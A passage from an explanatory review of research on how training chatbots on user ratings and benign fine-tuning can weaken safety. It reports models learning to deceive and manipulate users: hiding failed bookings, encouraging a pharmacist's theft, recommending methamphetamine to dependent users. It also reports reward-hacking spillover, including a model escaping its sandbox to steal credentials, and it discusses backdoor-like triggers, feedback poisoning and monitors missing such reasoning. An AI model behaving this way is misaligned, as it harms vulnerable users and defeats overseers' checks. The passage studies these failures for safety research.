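| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
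| Violation rate | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusal rate | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The gain in Love reactions is real for the aggressive version but less certain for the moderate one. In a million prompts, the baseline would receive about 1,000 Love reactions, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate gain runs from below 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while Meta assigned whole users to each version and some users give far more Love reactions than others.

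Much of the gain came from tone. Responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The policy also learned to say goodbye more often, because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data. Users tend to click the heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the moderate version, although its use of "bye" nearly tripled.

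The reported falls in helpfulness, 4% and 16%, are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Adding ten points to every score would shrink the percentages without changing which response scores higher. Under the usual assumption about how scores relate to preferences, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 points means raters would prefer the baseline's answers roughly 56% of the time.

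Han and colleagues write in their introduction that Love reactions rose "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but they acknowledge in their results section that safety regressed by similar amounts in both Love-trained versions. A safety reward model's score can fall because refusals are worded differently, so a lower score would not show that the policy gave more harmful answers. But the violation rates in an appendix also rose, by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points. That is about one extra violation for every 70 to 80 test prompts, or an increase of roughly 12% over the baseline's rate.

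It is unclear whether the increase is more than chance, because the paper gives neither the number of test prompts nor error bars. With 1,000 separate prompts for each version, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 3 points, twice the increase. A 1.4-point difference would exceed the margin of error only with about 4,200 prompts per version, or fewer if all versions answered the same prompts. The figures therefore contradict an unqualified claim that safety was maintained, but they don't show that Love training harmed it.

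The results also don't show a clear dose-response relationship. Tripling the Love weight nearly tripled the gain in Love reactions but did not change the violation rate. In the moderate version, violations rose and false refusals fell by similar amounts, as we would expect if the model had become more willing to comply with everything. In the aggressive version, false refusals barely changed. Perhaps a small amount of Love training makes the model refuse less and further training mostly affects tone, or perhaps these differences are noise.

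Two features of the test limit what it can show about erosion. First, the baseline had already been trained on helpfulness and safety, so the comparison shows only what the Love reward added to that training. Han and colleagues give no violation rate for Llama 3 70B before this training, so all three versions could be safer than the model they started from, or less safe. Second, the test prompts probably resembled the adversarial prompts used in training, where the safety reward was most active. The test could therefore have missed a change in how the model handles harmful requests in friendly, ordinary conversations.

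Han and colleagues favoured the moderate weight as a compromise. For future work, they suggested replacing the weight with a constraint that rewards Love only when a response also scores high on helpfulness.

### Later work

Two later projects did not repeat the safety comparison. Peng and colleagues used their corrected reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 prompts. The policy improved on all six benchmarks, which cover mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and writing. None of the benchmarks measures refusals, so it is unknown whether the 572 corrected labels protect the policy's refusals as well as they improved the reward model.

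*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained reward models to predict hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, written feedback, and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-up and replies agreed well with a reward model trained on hired annotators' preferences. The team still judged the user-signal models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

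Some of the reasons Nie and colleagues give match the Love experiment. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. Users also tended to wait for the final answer rather than rate a clarifying question, so the reward model scored long answers higher than questions. This could affect safety, because asking what the user means is often the best response to a request that might be harmful.

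The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions well by detecting the topic and ignoring the quality of the answer. The reward model also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

The team had seen that heavy optimisation could raise scores from one reward model while other measures got worse. Their twelfth version's responses scored higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on one trained on internal conversations. In the A/B test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. After that, the team kept annotators' preferences as the main reward. They used predictions of thumbs-up reactions and continued conversations only as additional scores for ranking candidate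 responses, and the best responses became examples for supervised fine-tuning.

This weakens the influence of user approval without removing it, because a refusal that ranks low is still left out of the training set. Nie and colleagues report that false refusals became rarer during the project. They give no violation rate for harmful requests, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the small increase Han and colleagues measured.

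## When a model learns to influence the people who rate it

Meta's chatbot, trained on Love reactions, mostly learned to earn them by being cheerful and saying goodbye, which didn't mislead anyone. But a model can also earn approval by influencing or deceiving the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety-trained models would learn to do this from ratings alone in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

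### Rounds of simulated feedback

Most of the experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the responses from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Williams and colleagues counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on both groups with KTO, the method for unpaired ratings. The updated model produced the conversations for the next round. They continued until the ratings stopped rising, then tested the highest-rated version, which a developer would probably release.

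KTO can only reinforce responses that the model already produces, and in most of the settings a safety-trained model almost never produces the harmful ones. Training can still lead to harmful responses over several rounds if users prefer answers that lean in that direction. Suppose the model's answers vary in how much they encourage a bad idea, following a bell curve, and users prefer the more encouraging ones. The best-rated sixteenth will then be about two standard deviations more encouraging than average. If training on them moves the average by one standard deviation per round and the spread stays the same, then after four rounds a typical answer will be more encouraging than all but about one in 30,000 of the original model's answers.

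These figures are invented, but the experiments followed a similar course. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

### Four settings

Williams and colleagues chose four chatbot uses where they expected problems. Another model wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice and could not memorise what worked.

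| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Confides a harmful urge, such as drinking or stealing, and wants approval | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or gambling | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
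| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever, described the theft as a loan and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. This is both sycophancy and a loss of safety training, because the model now helps with a crime it would previously have discouraged.

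The booking and action-advice settings involve manipulation in a stricter sense. Users tend to give low ratings when they hear about a booking error, so the model can get higher ratings by hiding it. In action advice, the simulated users who went ahead with the harmful activity enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model got higher ratings by persuading undecided users to go ahead.

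The original model already gave some bad advice in the action-advice setting and agreed with users' politics a great deal, so training made existing faults worse in both cases. In the therapy and booking settings, nearly all of the harmful behaviour was new.

Similar behaviour appeared in models other than Llama and with a training method other than KTO. Problematic behaviour also rose substantially in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, although Williams and colleagues spent less effort tuning the training for them. In early experiments, supervised fine-tuning on only the best-rated conversations, with no negative examples, led to similar behaviour, but more slowly and less reliably. A developer who uses thumbs-up ratings only to choose examples for the model to imitate could therefore still have this problem.

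### Targeting 2% of users

In these first experiments, every user was gameable, meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. This assumption is reasonable for the booking task, since no user can see the failed tool call, but implausible for therapy. Many people with a drinking problem would rate a chatbot higher if it tried to help them stop.

Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mixed groups of users. The chatbot received notes about each user, supposedly compiled from earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

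Some invented ratings show why this pays.

| Strategy | Rating from the gameable 2% | Rating from the other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for the 2% only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

If the model had to treat all users alike, the majority's ratings would protect the gameable minority, because encouraging everyone would sharply lower the average rating. Once the model can tell users apart, it can encourage only the gameable ones without losing the majority's ratings. The average rises by only 0.1, but ratings in conversations with gameable users rise by five points, and training acts on those conversations directly. The number of such conversations probably matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris from a tiny fraction of its training text.

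The notes about gullible users made gameable users easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues in tests where half the users were gameable. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target them even faster. They suggest that describing a user as gullible may at first make a safety-trained model more careful. The model made more mistakes when the opening messages were identical and it had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Targeting based on guesses can therefore also harm people who would never have rewarded the harmful behavior.

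User feedback differs from hired annotators' ratings in how much information the model has about the rater. A model usually has no information about the individual annotator, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Users have often revealed personal details throughout the conversation they are rating, and some chatbots also retain information from earlier conversations.

### Why average scores barely move

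If a model harms only 2% of users, the average harm across all users hardly rises. The harm may not appear at all on a standard benchmark, because the test questions contain nothing that identifies a user as gameable.

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and those trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from it. But adding a couple of lines to the prompt exposed harmful behavior. One trained model strongly advised against trying methamphetamine when the prompt didn't describe the user who asked, but recommended the drug when the prompt described the user as dependent on the chatbot and inclined to take its words as absolute truth.

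The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but this behaviour arose from ordinary optimisation. To find it, evaluators need to test the model with the kinds of users in its training data, and often only the developer has that data. None of the three benchmarks measured the violation rate on direct requests for harmful help, such as a stranger's question about explosives, so it is unknown whether these models also became more likely to comply with them.

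Better tests of manipulation now exist. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health, some with real stakes, involving participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether those tactics changed what people believed or did.

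Reading a model's reasoning may not help much in detecting this behavior. Williams and colleagues asked one of their therapy models to write down its reasons before answering, and it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the prompt said thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model advised against the drug in only one of 20 responses. The model had strong instructions to explain its motives, and written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. But a monitor looking for openly malicious intentions would have missed most of these cases.

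### Safety data and judges

Williams and colleagues tried to protect a model by mixing two public safety datasets into every round of training. The harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training set. The sycophancy and toxicity scores did improve, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the added data had worked.

The two results are compatible because the safety examples and the user ratings covered different situations. A model can do well on both by behaving well when a prompt resembles the safety data and encouraging users who resemble those whose ratings can be gamed. Meta's use of separate prompt sets for Love and safety made the same split possible.

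Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm score with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the removed conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best and none solved the problem.

In the booking task, filtering changed the form of the deception. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often let these answers through, even though it could see the failed tool call and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. This may be worse than the original lie, because travellers will eventually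 notice that they have no ticket, but probably not if they have decided to stay at home.

The filters failed differently in the therapy and political settings, where the judge removed most of the seriously harmful conversations but the model learned to produce them anyway. This is probably because users still preferred the more encouraging of the answers that passed. If slightly worse answers earn better ratings below the filter's cutoff, the model can extrapolate to answers above it. A developer would also have to prevent that pattern, which is much harder than deleting the worst answers.

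### How realistic is this?

The users in these experiments were simulated, and parts of the design favour the result. The booking tool always failed. In action advice, harmful choices led to good experiences. In therapy talk, gameable users were described in the simulation instructions as wanting approval, for example for overspending, so encouragement predictably earned a high reward. The more useful findings are that earlier safety training did not prevent the model from pursuing that reward, and that the model could learn to do so selectively.

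Williams and colleagues concede that some of the settings are unrealistic. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does, and the 2% result means it can emerge even if only a small minority of real users resemble the simulated ones. They expect such a minority to exist because people like having their views confirmed, rate answers before the consequences arrive, can't see everything a chatbot does, and sometimes want it to misbehave. They argue that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be expensive and ethically doubtful, so they point instead to a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

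This is a good answer to the claim that most people aren't so easily led, but it is less convincing about how strongly real feedback would affect a model. The simulated users rated every conversation, whereas about one in 1,000 messages to Meta's chatbot received a heart. If 2% of users were gameable and reacted as often as everyone else, a million messages would contain about 20 hearts from them. A large provider could still collect thousands, but they would be a small part of a noisy dataset. Meta also combined the Love reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, whereas the main simulations rewarded only user feedback.

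Ratings from real users provide some evidence of this incentive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for their potential to disempower users, roughly by distorting their beliefs, values or actions. For every type of disempowerment measured, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average. People choose whether to rate, so the figures may not represent everyone who had such a conversation. They also don't show that training on these ratings would make a model seek out such conversations. But a reward model trained on these real users' ratings could learn to give high scores to answers that risk disempowering users.

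Dividing users into a fixed gameable group and everyone else is probably too simple. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility depended on how the model framed its message, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. Some effects lasted at least a week, and people recovered less after repeated exposure. If vulnerability varies with the situation, targeting is harder because a model can't just learn to recognise a certain type of person. But many more than 2% of users may be vulnerable at some point, for example just after a divorce or late at night.

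Williams and colleagues also note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on companion apps, which were among the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback at the time. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because these apps may also attract more vulnerable users and encourage closer attachments than a general-purpose assistant.

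### Competing for an audience

A model can learn from users' approval without talking to them individually. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each text had a factual source: a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini compared two versions and each chose the one they preferred. The simpler form of training taught the model to imitate the preferred versions. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the simulated people's comments.

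GPT-4o then compared 1,024 new messages per task with their sources. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but misconduct became more common in most cases. These are some of the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original model | Misconduct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
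| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou summarise their findings with relative increases, which sound more dramatic than absolute ones. They report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation.

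The first two pairs combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain came from the Llama model trained only to imitate winners, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation came from the Llama model trained with text feedback. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama, and the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen. The 14.0% rise is also hard to distinguish from noise, because it means that about 27 of 1,024 pitches misrepresented the product instead of 23, and two of the three runs of GPT-4o's check gave the same rate before and after training.

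Qwen's social media result is much firmer. The number of posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, and the three runs gave very similar results. One source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. Llama's posts became more accurate on the same task, however, so training on audience approval does not always make posts less accurate.

The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age and income instead of biographies. On average, misrepresentation in sales again rose, by 18%, as did populist rhetoric in elections, by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

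They also ran a test with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This closely matches the simulated result, which is some reassurance that simulated preferences can carry over to humans. But it doesn't show that people were rewarding deception. Misrepresentation increased by only about 0.3 percentage points, so most of the six-point gain in preference must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, with the false claims as a by-product. In the booking experiment, by contrast, the lie itself earned the higher rating.

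### From gaming a score to other misconduct

A model that learns to deceive one kind of user might start to behave badly in other ways. Williams and colleagues saw some of this in a model trained only on action advice. When they tested it on the booking task, it consistently lied about failed bookings, although it had never received a reward for that.

Most research on such spillover deals with coding tasks, where the reward comes from automated tests instead of people. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Anthropic's November 2025 finding that learning to cheat on such tasks drastically increased other misconduct, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Later training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Similarly, safety data improved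 the therapy model's results on general tests, but the model continued to harm gameable users.

Anthropic later repeated the exercise on a larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment and stole credentials to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons, which safety training is meant to make a model refuse to do. It appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader and no misconduct that would earn a high reward.

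Other groups have found less spillover. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found that openly available models learned to cheat consistently but showed wider misconduct only in some tests and some training runs. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models that came to cheat often, even in unfamiliar environments, and found essentially no wider misconduct. They think the models may have learned a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition, but acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a different result.

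Cheating can therefore spread to more serious misconduct, including failure to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't always. None of these coding experiments used ratings from chatbot users, so they can't show how likely this spread is after training on such ratings. They do suggest looking for what OpenAI calls "reward-seeking", in which a model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. OpenAI reports that training versions of several leading models explicitly reason about what the grader wants. For a model trained on user feedback, the grader is the user. If such a model were reward-seeking, it might refuse a harmful request from someone who seemed to be testing it but help someone who seemed likely to be grateful.

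### Users who manipulate the ratings

Users can also manipulate the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that people with no special access can use feedback to plant false information in a model, which then repeats it to other users. The researchers demonstrated this with invented facts and extended it to misinformation and insecure code. A company that trains on ratings therefore has to consider why users gave them, as well as whether they are accurate. Users who praise a jailbroken model, as some did in the logs Liu and colleagues studied, could also affect the next model without intending to.

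## Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations

Supervised fine-tuning on harmless conversations can weaken a model's refusals, because training adjusts the same weights that produce them. This can happen even if a developer worried about feedback gaming ignores the ratings, deletes every harmful conversation from the logs and trains the model to imitate the rest, such as recipes, cover letters and help with spreadsheets. The effect is well documented, but its size varies widely between models, and some barely change.

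### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which OpenAI and Meta had trained for safety, on public sets of harmless instructions and answers. They used Alpaca, which has answers written by a language model, and Dolly, which has answers written by people. For Llama only, they also used LLaVA-Instruct, which is about images.

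After fine-tuning each model for one pass through the data, the researchers gave it 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the responses for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
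| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures for the same model differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions, which the researchers also used in the tests.

In both models, refusals of requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those that weakened most. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety, while extra passes through the data did not always add to it. The loss of safety could therefore differ between two companies that train on the same conversations.

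### Newer models

*SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, reports that other groups have since found the effect in several families of open models. But harmless data does not always do much harm. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained two Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the trained models' average scores were between 1.00 and 1.13 on a five-point scale where 1 is a clear refusal. The same paper reports that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can, under some conditions, also make it answer harmful ones. A company that uses complaints to correct false refusals should therefore check the violation rate after each correction.

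Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found large differences in safety between models fine-tuned on the same data. They wrote 1,000 harmless English examples with the help of a language model, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and fine-tuned six small models on them. They then counted how many of 440 harmful requests each model answered.

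| Model | Before | After training on English data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% |

The larger Gemma-3-4B hardly changed. Qwen3-0.6B seemed to become safer, but it also answered fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning, so it may just have become a worse model. Gemma-3-1B's result depended partly on the strength of the update. With a gentler update, it answered 44.1% of the harmful requests instead of 65.5%.

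Hawkins and colleagues also translated the training data into eight languages. Gemma-3-4B, which had been stable in English, answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training on the Portuguese version. A company that retrains on chats from around the world but tests refusals only in English could miss this change.

Results can conflict even for the same model and dataset. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, substantially weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, also trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, among other datasets, and found that it was about as safe afterward as before.

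When training stopped may explain part of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested their models after each of five passes through the data. Harmful responses generally became more common during the first two passes, then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were back near their starting rates, Qwen3-4B was safer than before, and only Llama-3.2-1B was worse on average. A developer who makes a single pass could release the model near its least safe point.

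Automated judges can also misclassify incoherent replies as unsafe. Some models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer every prompt, including harmful requests, with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these useless replies unsafe. Part of the apparent loss of safety in such studies may therefore be a loss of coherence.

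These newer experiments all used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They don't show how much a leading commercial model would change.

### Adding 100,000 real chats

None of these datasets came from chatbot logs. The most useful source of evidence about real conversations is *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly published recipe for turning a pretrained model into a chatbot. Its supervised fine-tuning data contains 939,344 examples. About 111,000 of them teach the model to decline harmful or otherwise unsuitable requests, and another 100,000 come from the WildChat logs.

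The team then left out one ingredient at a time and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the rest. The safety score below averages six tests, and AlpacaEval compares the quality of answers to general requests. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training data | Safety | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 93.1 | 12.4 |
| Without WildChat | 95.2 | 7.5 |
| Without the safety data | 74.7 | 12.4 |

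Including the real chats lowered the safety score by about two points and raised the chat score by nearly five. The drop in safety is modest, and part of it could be chance because the comparison has no error bars. Leaving out the safety data lowered the safety score by over 18 points.

This experiment differs somewhat from retraining a deployed model because the Llama model had no safety training beforehand and learned to refuse from the same mixture that contained the chats. The result shows how real conversations interfere with simultaneous safety training. If a company fine-tuned a finished chatbot on its logs without any safety examples, nothing would counteract the interference.

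### What one update does to refusals

The mathematics of a single training step explains how training on a recipe can affect a refusal. Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model assigns low probability to the example responses. For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the learning rate η scales that step.

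Now define a second loss that the developer doesn't train on, the safety loss. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) uses the loss on safe responses minus the loss on harmful ones, so a lower value means that the model favours safe responses more strongly. For a small step,

change in safety loss ≈ −η × (g_user · g_safety)

where g_user is the gradient from the user's conversation and g_safety is the gradient of the safety loss. The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, learning the conversation also makes the model safer. If they are opposed, the inner product is negative and the safety loss rises.

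Take an invented model with two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a safety gradient of (1, 2).

| Conversation | Gradient | Inner product with (1, 2) | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | (3, 1) | 3 + 2 = 5 | −0.5 |
| Spreadsheet | (4, −2) | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 |
| Recipe | (2, −3) | 2 − 6 = −4 | +0.4 |

Training on the recipe weakens the model's refusals, even though the recipe is as harmless as the poem. The model has to raise the second weight to learn the recipe, but refusals depend on that weight staying low. In a real model, this conflict might arise because learning to begin an answer with "Sure, here's how" also makes that opening more likely after other requests.

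Developers train on batches and average the gradients of the examples in each one. The three conversations have an average gradient of about (3, −1.33), which lowers the safety loss by only 0.03. Without the recipe conversation, the average is (3.5, −0.5) and the safety loss falls by 0.25. A batch can therefore lower the safety loss and still contain an example that the developer would do better to remove.

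The formula is an approximation, and it is least informative just after successful safety training. If training has brought the safety loss to a minimum, the gradient of that loss is zero and the formula predicts no damage from any conversation. The damage then depends on how steeply the loss curves upward in the direction the weights move. Suppose the safety loss is 5a² + 0.5b², where a and b are the distances of two weights from their values at the minimum. Moving a by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05, while moving b by the same amount raises it by 0.005. After the move in a, the gradient is no longer zero, and the formula predicts that a second identical move will add 0.1, but the true increase is 0.15. Checking the formula only before fine-tuning can therefore miss damage that builds up over many steps.

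### Tracing the damage to particular examples

If opposed gradients cause the damage, a developer should be able to find the responsible examples and delete them. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found signs that a small part of a dataset can cause most of the harm. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues tried to find and delete such examples across the entire *Tulu 3* mixture.

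They first computed a compressed gradient for each of the 939,343 examples, using a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. To save time, they used only its last four blocks of layers, and the job took about an hour on eight graphics processors. They did the same for 43,469 unsafe responses from a public dataset called SafeRLHF. An example whose gradient resembles that of an unsafe response changes the weights in a similar way to training on the unsafe response itself. The team removed the 20% of examples with the closest resemblance and fine-tuned four models on the remainder, three times each. (DataShield and other filters score examples differently for the same purpose.)

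The main test was an attack that appends a string of characters to a harmful request and optimises the string to make the model more likely to comply. The table gives the attack's success rate.

| Model | Full mixture | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
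| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

The paper reports a reduction of "up to 22%" in the attack's success rate, which is the relative figure for Qwen and equals nearly 11 percentage points. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the rate fell by 4.7 points, but deleting examples at random also lowered it by 2 points.

A second attack starts with innocent questions and works towards the harmful request over several turns. Its success rate fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. The models refused harmless requests about as often as before, so they had not become safer just by refusing more requests of every kind.

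For comparison, the team asked a language model to read every example and removed the 20% it judged least safe. This barely helped the three smallest models, which is good evidence that the troublesome examples don't look dangerous and that a company can't find them just by screening its logs for harmful content.

### Which examples the filter removed

Real chats were not unusually harmful by this measure. The filter removed 18.7% of the WildChat examples, slightly less than its 20% average.

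| Part of the mixture | Share removed |
|---|---|
| NuminaMath (worked mathematics) | 7.9% |
| WildChat (real chats) | 18.7% |
| FLAN (standard language tasks) | 22.1% |
| No Robots (answers by expert writers) | 31.9% |
| WildJailbreak (safety data) | 39.4% |
| WildGuardMix (safety data) | 41.0% |

Within WildChat, the filter removed English conversations more often than those in other languages. In one removed example, the user types "hi" and the model's reply is a greeting and an offer to help. In the mathematics and coding data, the filter tended to remove failed attempts to run code, simple requests for a Python function, and word problems solved by plain arithmetic. It more often kept algebra and longer mathematical modelling. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a general habit of immediate compliance.

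They call these patterns "suggestive rather than established". Removing the whole selected fifth improved safety, but the experiment doesn't show which examples in it were responsible. Failed code may merely be common among examples that matter for another reason. To find out, someone would have to remove only the failed code, retrain the model and repeat the attacks.

The filter discarded a surprisingly large share of the safety data, about 40,000 of the 100,000 examples in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, including some plain refusals. This is possibly because the method computes gradients over the full text, so a refusal to discuss a crime may resemble a harmful answer about the same crime. When Reddy and colleagues removed 40% of the mixture instead of 20%, the attack's success rate on the smaller Llama rose from 30.3% to 39.0%, about the same as with no filtering. They infer that the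 filter had begun to delete data that supports safety. Exempting the safety datasets might therefore work better, but they don't report testing this.

They also give no attack results from before fine-tuning. The comparison therefore shows that one version of the mixture produces safer models than another, but not whether, or by how much, training on the full mixture reduced safety.

Another of their experiments suggests a limit to screening data in advance. Models trained on insecure code can begin to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. The team compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the resulting bad behaviour. In a Mistral model that had already gone wrong, the insecure example resembled the bad behaviour more than the secure one did in 86.5% of random pairs. In the original Mistral model, the figure was 43.1%, slightly worse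 than guessing. The comparison therefore showed the connection only after the model had gone wrong, too late to screen the data.

### Why refusals are so easy to dislodge

Gradients can help identify which examples conflict with refusals, but they don't explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals so easily while leaving grammar intact. One explanation is that refusals depend too heavily on the first few words of the response.

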